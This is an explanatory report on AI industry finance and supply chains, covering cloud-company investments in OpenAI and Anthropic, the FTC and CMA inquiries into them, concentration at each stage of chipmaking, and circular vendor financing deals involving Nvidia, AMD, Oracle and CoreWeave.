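Google invested $550 million in Anthropic in early 2023 and agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024. Neither investor's shares carried voting rights. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had two large cloud suppliers from the start of these deals.

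Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment. It also promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google's investment. Anthropic also agreed to help Amazon develop its Trainium chips and to offer Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon service that gives business customers a choice of AI models.

Both cloud companies have since agreed to invest tens of billions of dollars more, and Anthropic's spending promises have grown even faster. The table combines the FTC's figures for 2024 with the later ones.

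| Partnership | Invested by end of 2024 | Cloud spending promised by then | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "billions" | Microsoft held about 27% at the end of 2025; OpenAI can use any cloud and has promised a further $250 billion to Azure |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | at least $4 billion, before Amazon's second investment | Amazon held an estimated mid-to-high-teens percentage in June; Anthropic has promised more than $100 billion over ten years |
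| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion | Google held about 14% in June, with a limit of 15%; Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion |

The shares have gained far more than the cloud companies could have earned from the original spending promises. Nolan reports that Amazon invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and valued its holding at about $74 billion in April 2026. The $74 billion figure was based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic, about a quarter of the valuation at which the company later went public.

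### An illustration: what a $1 billion stake costs a cloud company

In a hypothetical deal, a cloud company buys $1 billion of new shares in a lab. The lab spends $800 million of the money renting that company's servers and $200 million on salaries and other costs. The cloud company gets the $800 million back as revenue, but it has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity that the lab uses. The net cost of the stake therefore depends on the cloud company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service.

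Microsoft has reported a 68% gross margin for its whole cloud business, which includes office software. The margin on AI computing sold to a large lab at a discount is probably much lower, so the table also shows two lower margins.

| Gross margin | Cost of supplying the $800 million of computing | Net cost of the $1 billion stake |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | $256 million | $456 million |
| 40% | $480 million | $680 million |
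| 20% | $640 million | $840 million |

In every case the cloud company owns $1 billion of shares and reports $800 million of extra revenue. The saving is real only if the company could not have sold the same computing to someone else. If another customer would have paid the full $800 million, the stake costs $1 billion, whatever the margin. Microsoft and Amazon both said in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted, so the true cost was probably closer to $1 billion than the table shows. The saving would be larger when demand is weak and the lab uses machines that would otherwise sit idle.

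The FTC's staff called this arrangement "circular spending" and saw it as a way for cloud companies to reduce their possible losses. Internal documents from several companies suggested that the investments and cloud contracts were linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that its own were separate and that different teams negotiated them. One document listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among the reasons for the partnership. Another described the risk as small because the cloud company could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the lab could not pay.

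### What the FTC found

The FTC opened its study in January 2024 by ordering Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic to hand over information. It used what they provided up to September 2024. The staff looked for effects on how easily a lab could leave its cloud company, what the cloud company learned about the lab, and whether other developers could still get compute.

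Spending commitments and exclusivity clauses made it harder for a lab to leave its cloud provider, and the lab might need to stay to receive its next investment. Moving was also slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still doing so 17 months later. Amazon and Google offered their own accelerators only through their own clouds, and switching chips required a lab to rewrite some of its software.

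The labs have since gained more freedom than this evidence might have suggested. OpenAI negotiated an end to its exclusivity, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. But Anthropic has now promised to spend so much that it can divide new work among its suppliers more easily than it can stop paying one of them.

The staff also found that the partnerships gave cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. One cloud company saw a lab's weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other. A cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". In return, the labs got technical help, influence over chip design and discounts significantly larger than some publicly available ones. All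 three cloud companies also compete with the labs they back. The published evidence establishes that the cloud companies had access to sensitive information, but not that a lab lost business because of it.

The strongest evidence about rivals' access to compute was a 2023 document in which a cloud company admitted that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed many GPUs for short periods and could not commit to long contracts. The staff did not know whether this problem had continued. Another internal document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs. A cloud company that owns part of a lab has a reason to favour it, but these documents do not distinguish the effect of that motive from the effect of the general chip shortage.

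According to PYMNTS's *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships*, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the study showed how such partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the study but objected to its section on possible effects, which they called speculation based on three partnerships (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The staff had written that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond their scope, so the study is better evidence of what the contracts contained than of whether they harmed competition.

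### What the UK regulator found

The CMA considered the narrower legal question of whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. It opened its review in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave.

UK merger law distinguishes "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy, from "de facto control", the ability to decide it. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had not thought the deal worth investigating that year, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and too much time had since passed to review it. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had later gained de facto control.

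The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but not control. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before the public did, and OpenAI's staff and executives played a large part in his return. OpenAI had also found other investors and signed a deal with Apple. But the CMA concluded that Microsoft could use its supply of compute to put significant pressure on OpenAI. During the review, OpenAI first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, then gave examples of how Microsoft had used its hold over OpenAI's critical inputs.

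Timing affected the result because the CMA relied particularly on recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute, and the companies had announced the loosening of their exclusive arrangement only six weeks before the decision. The CMA never reached the question of whether the partnership raised competition concerns. In 2024 it had also decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic did not qualify for investigation under merger law.

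### The companies' reply, and what regulators did next

The cloud companies reply that their investments created new competitors. Microsoft told the CMA that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise in 2023 to sell directly to Microsoft's business customers, and had connected ChatGPT to Google's file-storage service. Anthropic's models likewise compete with Google's Gemini. The argument has some weight because venture firms were reluctant to fund the labs in 2021, so the labs could not easily have raised such sums elsewhere.

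OpenAI's independence had limits, though. In 2023 it asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, although the other company seems to have built its product with OpenAI's API. The reply also applies only to the labs that cloud companies chose to back. The FTC found that these companies were by far the largest source of money and compute for OpenAI and Anthropic, so a new lab without such a partner was at a serious disadvantage. The deals probably increased competition among models while strengthening the position of the three largest cloud providers.

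Regulators have not broken up any of the three partnerships, but their attention may have influenced Microsoft's decision to give up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while the inquiries were under way. Lawyers disagreed about what would follow the FTC's study. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement* predicted closer scrutiny under the Trump administration, while Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the study's significance uncertain. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair in January 2025, had written that large technology companies must not control AI innovators to blunt competition, but also that regulation could strangle the technology.

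In the UK, the CMA's separate inquiry into cloud services ended in July 2025 with a recommendation that the CMA consider using its newer powers over digital markets against Amazon and Microsoft. Nine months later, OpenAI's own negotiations with Microsoft freed it to sell its products through any cloud.

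## 2022 to 2026: the chip supply chain becomes the limit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the labs and their cloud partners wanted more accelerators than Nvidia could deliver. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $4.3 billion in the quarter to April 2023 to $10.3 billion in the following quarter. Even so, in late 2023 analysts at the bank UBS estimated that customers had to wait eight to eleven months for the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time.

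Paying more could not shorten the wait much, because the shortage was in advanced packaging, the late manufacturing step in which TSMC joins a processor to its memory. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the company could meet only about 80% of customers' needs for this step. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity quickly, from 13,000–16,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to Epoch AI. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives an estimate of 130,000 for the end of 2026. Accelerators were still scarce in December 2026, because by then other stages had run short too.

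### From design software to a finished wafer

Nvidia's Rubin, which went into volume production in 2026, is a typical modern accelerator. It has two large processor chips, or dies, and eight stacks of memory holding 288 gigabytes in total, mounted as one unit.

Nvidia's engineers design the processor with software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a pattern of billions of transistors and checks it for errors. The main suppliers of this software are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens of Germany. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, puts the top three firms' combined market share at 74%. A newcomer would need detailed data on how each foundry's process behaves, but foundries share this data mainly with suppliers they already work with. Chip designers also avoid unproven tools because an error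 that reaches manufacturing can cost tens of millions of dollars and delay the chip by several months.

Nvidia designs about 86% of accelerators, by Akimitsu's figures. Its main competitors, AMD, Google and Amazon, are also American. A new chip takes several years to design. Most AI software already runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a rival has to offer customers enough to justify rewriting their software.

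TSMC prints the design onto wafers with EUV machines, which only ASML makes. Nikon and Canon of Japan, which once led the lithography business, never brought an EUV machine to market. ASML also relies on specialists that would be hard to replace, including the German companies Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts ASML's output at about 70 EUV machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. Five companies, including ASML, sell 70% of all chipmaking equipment, and five others sell 90% of the blank wafers.

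Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which is now the name of a generation of technology and no longer a measurement of any part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Its only close competitors are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Akimitsu puts 92% of leading-edge production in Taiwan, but that figure comes from a 2021 study, before TSMC's first Arizona factory opened, so today's share is probably somewhat lower.

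Even TSMC cannot add capacity quickly, because it has to build a cleanroom, a hall with almost no dust, before it can install any machines. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. A new entrant would need longer, because it would have to raise its yield, the share of chips that work, through experience. It would also have to persuade customers to redesign their chips, since a design for one foundry's process does not work on another's.

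TSMC has also been cautious. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 2026) notes that TSMC's capital expenditure did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. This made commercial sense because most of a chip factory's costs continue when orders stop.

### Memory, packaging and racks

A processor can work only as fast as data reaches it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster by stacking 8 or 12 thin memory chips, connecting them with thousands of vertical wires, and placing the stack right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States, make essentially all of it.

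One faulty layer can ruin a whole stack, so a manufacturer needs very high yields to make money. Each new version must also pass the accelerator designer's tests, which even experienced firms can fail. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Nvidia wanted its newest memory to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, and that Micron trailed SK Hynix and Samsung in reaching this speed.

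HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data, and the version that Rubin uses needs nearly four times as much. When the three firms make more HBM, they have much less capacity left to make memory for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) links AI demand to memory shortages across many industries and warns that the new factories could later leave the industry with too much capacity.

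TSMC then packages the processor and the memory together. Its method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board. TSMC has about 90% of this market, but alternatives to it are more developed in packaging than in fabrication. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States have done some CoWoS work for TSMC's customers, and Intel has its own method, EMIB, which Google and Amazon have begun to use. But the packager works with expensive parts that others have finished, and a failure wastes both the processor and the memory.

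Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the finished accelerators into racks. A Vera Rubin rack contains 72 accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors. Each processor has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as in the previous generation. The rack holds about 21 terabytes of HBM and 55 terabytes of ordinary memory, both largely from the same three memory makers.

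Assembly is easier to enter than the earlier stages, but it takes a lot of working capital. At Foxconn's price of about $9.1 million per rack, a hundred racks waiting for one missing part tie up more than $900 million. Small parts do run short. Broadcom has named optical components and printed circuit boards as limits on its output, alongside wafers and packaging, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (December 4, 2026).

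### How concentrated each stage is

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. US agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

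Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For HBM, 10,000 divided by 4,174 is about 2.4. The market has three firms, but the result is lower because the leader is much larger than the other two. Shares of 57%, 22% and 21% produce an index of 4,174. In packaging, TSMC's 90% share alone adds 8,100 points. Akimitsu does not count the remaining 10%, which would add at most 100 points, if one firm held all of it.

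| Market | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge (EUV) lithography | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu concludes that the supply chain is more concentrated closer to the physical inputs, while regulators have focused on models and clouds, as in the FTC and CMA inquiries described earlier. A US or British merger review can't create a second EUV manufacturer. Akimitsu therefore expects governments to use industrial policy and export controls to address concentration in the physical inputs.

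The figures for the physical stages are more reliable than the one for models, which comes from a single day's traffic in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. Its users are more likely than most to compare models, and the figure excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Chinese model developers had about 66% of the traffic, which is hard to reconcile with the labs' revenues. The true index for models is probably higher. The cloud figure covers revenue from all cloud services, including ordinary storage and databases, so it is a poor measure of who controls AI chips.

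The packaging score depends on which processes count as part of the market. CoWoS is TSMC's own process, so TSMC is bound to have a very large share of it. Including Intel's EMIB would give a lower score, and the difference will grow if Google and Amazon move more chips to EMIB. The ranking would not change much, because EUV lithography has one supplier under any definition.

### Losing an input or paying more for it

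Akimitsu argues that the main danger at these stages is losing an input, and that a higher price matters much less. If an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, doubling its price raises the product's cost by about 1%. If the input disappears and nothing can replace it, production stops, however cheap the input was.

The study's clearest example is gallium, a metal used in some chips. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply, which gives the market a concentration index (HHI) of 9,804. In 2024, China banned gallium exports to the United States. The price outside China rose sharply, but this hardly affected the cost of making chips because gallium is such a small part of it.

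The same argument applies to EUV machines, without which Rubin chips could not be made. In the 2ooks notes, Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI chips needs about 3.5 of these machines. At a little over $200 million each, they cost less than $1 billion, compared with as much as $50 billion for the gigawatt. If ASML doubled its price, the total would rise by at most 2%, and the owner would keep using the machines for years afterwards.

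The argument works less well for HBM, although Akimitsu extends it to the whole supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of leading AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. A 10% increase in the price of HBM therefore adds more than 6% to the cost of components. The effect on the final customer is smaller because of Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia has a gross margin of 70%, components account for at most 30% of the price and HBM for at most about 19%. That share is still large enough for the price of HBM to matter. Spending on HBM by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon grew by about $20 billion in 2025.

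A more general objection, which Akimitsu accepts and credits to the economist Carl Shapiro, is that concentration is not the same as market power. A firm with a very high market share may be unable to raise its price if new competitors could enter easily or if its customers are powerful. ASML has the whole EUV market, but its gross margin in 2024 was about 51%, well below the roughly 70% Nvidia earned with a smaller share of its own market. ASML has to stay on good terms with its few very large customers, three of which once owned part of it.

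TSMC's recent results also support the objection. Its share of advanced chipmaking was about as high in 2023 as in 2026, but its gross margin rose from 54% to 66%. Fuller factories explain some of the increase, but a higher margin at a similar market share suggests that TSMC's power over prices grew mainly because customers had become desperate for capacity. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who thought TSMC used its October 2026 earnings call to assert its bargaining power more openly than before.

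### Who gets the scarce capacity

TSMC and the memory makers have raised prices during the shortage, but they mostly ration capacity and don't auction it to the highest bidder each month. A customer is more likely to get capacity if it pays early, commits to large volumes for several years, or is one the supplier most wants to keep.

Nvidia has done all three. In January 2024 it had about $5 billion in prepaid supply agreements and $16.1 billion of commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity. By October 2025 the commitments had passed $50 billion. A prepayment gives the supplier money to build with, but the customer shares the loss if demand falls. According to the 2ooks notes, Patel says early commitments secured Nvidia more than 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027, ahead of Google and Amazon. This is an analyst's estimate, reported second-hand, and TSMC doesn't publish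 how it divides its capacity.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) cites reports that large customers offered to pay for SK Hynix's new memory production lines, and even the EUV machines inside them. In October 2025 OpenAI signed agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for a supply that could reach 900,000 memory wafers a month, up to 40% of world output, according to Contrary Research. That figure was a target for the Stargate data centres, not a firm order, but an announcement on that scale gives other buyers a reason to sign supply agreements early.

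Long contracts can make it harder for buyers to get more HBM. Chiam and colleagues found that prices for ordinary memory rose so fast in early 2026 that it became about as profitable as HBM sold at the prices already agreed. Memory makers then had little reason to switch more wafers to HBM until customers offered better terms for 2027.

Priority matters most at TSMC, which Chiam and colleagues describe as a "kingmaker". Until 2025, phones and personal computers took most of its 3-nanometre output. The analysts expected AI chips to take just under 60% of that output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. AI customers buy larger and more expensive chips and account for most of TSMC's recent growth. The labs' long compute commitments also assure TSMC that orders will continue, so a contract between a lab and a cloud company can affect which chips a factory in Taiwan makes two years later.

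All of this favours companies with large balance sheets. In a hypothetical example, two chip designers must each pay $2 billion one year in advance to secure memory. Financing this costs $80 million for an established company that can borrow at 4%, and $400 million for a start-up whose investors expect a 20% return. The start-up could also lose everything if its chip is late, while the established company can use the memory in another product. A supplier therefore has good reason to prefer the established company even if both offer the same price.

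Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, though its later data put their share of packaging at 80% to 85%. Smaller designers have trouble getting capacity even for older technology. In July 2026, *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) described firms that had orders from customers but could not get anyone to make the chips. A new competitor therefore needs money for capacity well before it has anything to sell. This doesn't prove that suppliers favour large firms unfairly, since the same four designers also have most of the demand.

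### Why Google and Amazon design their own chips

Nvidia's high gross margin gives its largest customers a strong reason to design their own accelerators and keep part of that margin. Google and Amazon also know what their data centres run, so they can leave out features they don't need. A company with its own chip also has an alternative when Nvidia is sold out or raises its prices.

The savings have to cover the cost of the design. If designing an accelerator and writing its software costs $1 billion, and each chip then saves $10,000 compared with buying from Nvidia, the project breaks even at 100,000 chips. Few other companies could use that many, but a hyperscaler can use them in one large site.

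Google decides how the TPU should carry out calculations, and Broadcom turns that plan into a layout TSMC can manufacture. Broadcom also contributes circuits it has already developed, such as the very fast links between chips. It then arranges the wafers, memory and packaging and delivers the finished chips. Amazon designs more of its Trainium chip in-house, through Annapurna Labs, a chip company it bought in 2015, and uses outside firms for parts of the work.

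Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter to August 2, 2026, more than triple the figure a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026). Much of the growth comes from AI labs. Millward (2026) reports in *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, now sees OpenAI and Anthropic becoming hyperscalers themselves. Broadcom has also supported sales to the labs with a guarantee, as loans and backstops became more common in 2026.

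Custom chips have made the biggest buyers less dependent on Nvidia. Anthropic divides its work among three kinds of accelerator, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so both must perform well enough for frontier models. But TPU customers pay Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's, and Google and Amazon still buy Nvidia's chips, partly because their cloud customers ask for them.

Custom chips have changed little further up the supply chain, because they still depend on TSMC and the same three makers of HBM. In 2025 Nvidia's main accelerators and Amazon's Trainium2 used versions of an older process, while Google's newest TPU had already moved to 3 nanometres. Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 followed in 2026, so the three companies now compete more directly for TSMC's wafers. Google and Amazon have found the most flexibility in packaging, where they can turn to Intel.

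### Which stage limits output now

The scarcest input limits how many accelerators the industry can finish. If TSMC can make processors for ten million accelerators and package twelve million, but memory makers can supply enough HBM for only eight million, the industry can finish eight million. Increasing output would then require more HBM, and extra packaging capacity would not help.

Packaging was the main limit in 2023 and, according to Epoch AI, again in late 2024 and early 2025. HBM became the main limit during 2025, as TSMC expanded packaging and accelerators began to carry more memory. Processor wafers were a milder constraint, because the four large designers used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025 and could outbid phone makers for more. There are now fewer phone wafers to bid for, and few will remain in 2027 if AI chips take 86% of 3-nanometre wafers, as Chiam and colleagues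 expect.

Analysts disagreed in 2026 about which shortage was worst. In March, Chiam and colleagues named 3-nanometre wafers as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, followed by memory, and said packaging was easing. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that the supply of 3-nanometre wafers had become even tighter, and that packaging was still short, with shortages spreading to equipment and materials. Cortex Advisory, in *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026), expected TSMC's packaging shortfall to shrink from about 20% to 10% over the year and considered HBM the real limit. AsiaAI.FYI expected packaging to stay a significant bottleneck until at least 2028, although TSMC planned to double its capacity to 260,000 wafers a month by then.

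These accounts can be reconciled because customers face different shortages. A customer with plenty of reserved memory runs out of wafers first, while another with a good position at TSMC may be waiting for HBM. Packaging capacity can also grow a great deal and still fall short of demand. As Chiam and colleagues point out, TSMC had little reason to build more packaging than its supply of processor wafers could fill, so capacity at the two stages tends to stay close.

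The most recent evidence suggests that wafer supply is the limit. In October, the gap between supply and demand was still large, according to C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC added capacity (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). In early December, EconoTimes reported that Broadcom needed more wafers from TSMC.

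TSMC has an interest in talking up demand, particularly on a day when Asian chip shares were falling over doubts about AI spending. But it is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, and would suffer badly if the orders disappeared. It says it checks its customers' forecasts against their finances, their progress on data centres and the available electricity, and it has sent a team to the United States to look at power supplies and construction sites.

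Those checks matter because chips can also arrive before there is anywhere to put them. When analysts called Broadcom's September forecast conservative, Tan replied that the company could ship "significantly more" but was not sure that customers could install the chips on time. In June, Wei had named electricity as one of the limits, along with chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*). In the United States, a typical new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection. Wafers and HBM were probably the tightest inputs for buyers as a group at the end of 2026, but a lab can't use more chips if its cloud provider has no powered building to put them in.

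New factories should ease the wafer shortage from 2028. Patel expects EUV machines to be the limit from about then until 2030, because every new advanced factory needs them and ASML can raise its output only slowly. He estimates that about 700 machines will exist by 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that is enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips if they made nothing else, but phones, computers and ordinary memory will need many of the same machines, so the actual maximum is lower.

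## 2025 to 2026: suppliers buy stakes in their own customers

During the chip shortage, Nvidia could sell nearly every accelerator its suppliers allowed it to build, at a gross margin of about 75%, and it began to invest much of the profit in companies that buy its chips. In the six months to July 26, 2026, it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025 (Nvidia, 2026). Critics call this circular financing, meaning that a supplier funds a customer, which then spends the money with the supplier. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AMD have made similar deals.

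### Signed contracts and letters of intent

The best-known of these deals, between Nvidia and OpenAI, never became a contract. In September 2025 the companies signed a letter of intent, a statement of what they hoped to agree later. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paying in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That works out to about $10 billion per gigawatt, and a gigawatt needs roughly $35 billion of computing equipment, so Nvidia would have returned roughly a third of its revenue from the deal to OpenAI in exchange for shares. Fortune (2025) reported within days that the plan had added to investors' unease about a bubble.

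By February 2026 the plan had lapsed. Cen and colleagues found 31 documents from that month about Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, which gave different amounts. One described a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, which Huang said was "never a commitment", while another put the expected deal at roughly $20 billion. Nvidia eventually agreed to buy $30 billion of shares, for a stake of about 3.5%, in a funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

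That summer, a signed deal again differed from what had been reported. *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis's online map of these deals, notes that the $600 billion of Nvidia financing for OpenAI reported in July became a signed guarantee of $105 billion in August.

In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in selling accelerators, gave its customer OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in blocks as it buys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and it gets the last block only if AMD's share price reaches $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. The warrants work like a discount that grows with AMD's share price, and AMD's other shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller share of the company.

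Oracle's contract with OpenAI involves no shares. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years, an average of about $60 billion a year, when its 2025 revenue was about $13 billion. The contract is still part of a circular flow of money, because Oracle spends billions on Nvidia chips for the OpenAI sites and Nvidia is one of OpenAI's main backers, as a Bloomberg report quoted by Asia Times pointed out.

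| Deal | Investment | Linked purchase | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 | up to $100 billion | at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems | letter of intent, lapsed |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, February 2026 | $30 billion | no fixed payment per gigawatt | signed |
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares | up to 6 GW of AMD chips | signed; OpenAI earns the shares in stages |
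| Oracle and OpenAI, 2025 | none | about $300 billion of computing | signed |
| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, November 2025 | up to $5 billion from Microsoft and $10 billion from Nvidia | $30 billion of Azure computing | signed; both bought more shares alongside the IPO |
| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | $15 billion, then up to $35 billion on conditions | a further $100 billion of Amazon computing over eight years | signed; the second part is conditional |
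| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | $5 billion, then up to $20 billion on conditions | more than $100 billion over ten years | first part paid |
| Google and Anthropic, April 2026 | $10 billion, then up to $30 billion on conditions | at least $121.3 billion | first part paid |

In the signed deals between cloud companies and labs, the lab's purchases are worth two to four times the cloud company's maximum investment. The lab has to get the rest of the money from its customers, other investors or lenders.

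### How CoreWeave pays for its chips

CoreWeave started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and now rents Nvidia accelerators to labs and large technology companies. Nvidia is its supplier, shareholder and customer. MishTalk's *Circular Investment Deals in AI Look Similar to the Dot-Com Bubble*, a blog post relaying the Wall Street Journal, put Nvidia's stake at about 5% in 2025. Nvidia bought another $2 billion of shares in January 2026. OpenAI is also a customer and shareholder, and invested $350 million before CoreWeave's stock market listing. Microsoft, a shareholder in OpenAI, was CoreWeave's largest customer at the time.

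A neocloud like CoreWeave usually finds the customer before it buys the chips. The customer signs a contract for several years, and the neocloud sets up a subsidiary that holds the contract and the chips and borrows against both. CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion this way in 2023, with its Nvidia H100 chips as collateral, and about $7.5 billion the following year. The customer's payments cover the running costs and the loan before CoreWeave's shareholders get anything. If the customer stops paying, the lender can seize the chips, but by then they may be worth much less.

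In a hypothetical example, a subsidiary buys $1 billion of equipment. It borrows $800 million of the price at 9% interest and must repay the loan in equal amounts over four years. The table shows one year's figures in three situations.

| | Customer pays in full | Customer leaves and a new one pays half | Customer leaves and the supplier pays a guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent received | $400 million | $200 million | $350 million |
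| Running costs | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Loan payment | $247 million | $247 million | $247 million |
| Left over | $53 million | –$147 million | $3 million |

The lender mostly worries about the middle column. A backstop, which is the supplier's promise to rent unsold capacity, turns that column into the right-hand one, so a bank will lend more, or lend to a neocloud whose customers have weaker credit. *The AI industry's favorite lender is back in business* (Nolan, 2026) puts the limit of Nvidia's backstop for CoreWeave at $6.3 billion, for capacity left without a customer between now and 2032.

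The promise can make sense for Nvidia too. If all the equipment in the example is Nvidia's, the sale earns it a gross profit of about $750 million. If the customer leaves after two years, Nvidia pays $700 million for the remaining two and recovers $400 million by renting the capacity to someone else at half price. The backstop then costs it $300 million, leaving about $450 million of the gross profit. Morningstar adds that Nvidia has little reason to push too many chips onto CoreWeave when it must pay for the excess. But this reasoning assumes that customers fail independently of one another. If many left at once, nobody might want the capacity even at half price, and Nvidia would be selling fewer new chips at the same time.

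### The case against circular deals

Critics argue that a supplier that funds its customers makes demand look stronger than it is. Jim Chanos, a short seller who makes money when share prices fall, has asked why "the sellers keep subsidizing the buyers" if demand for compute is infinite, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Circular AI Deals Reminiscent of Disastrous Dot.Com Vendor Financing of the 1990s*. Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)* accuses Nvidia of inflating its revenue.

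In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) extends the charge to the cloud companies. He counts $13 billion that Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and $10 billion from Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2026 alone. Some of this money comes back to them directly when Anthropic rents their servers. Baker thinks the indirect effect was also very important, because backing from two large companies made other investors more willing to fund Anthropic. On this view, the suppliers did more to create demand for their servers than their own investments show.

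A supplier that invests in its customers also risks losing revenue from them just as its investments lose value. The International Monetary Fund warned of this in October 2026, in a passage that Francis quotes. For example, if demand for rented chips fell, Nvidia would lose sales to CoreWeave, its CoreWeave shares would lose value, and it might have to start paying for unsold capacity.

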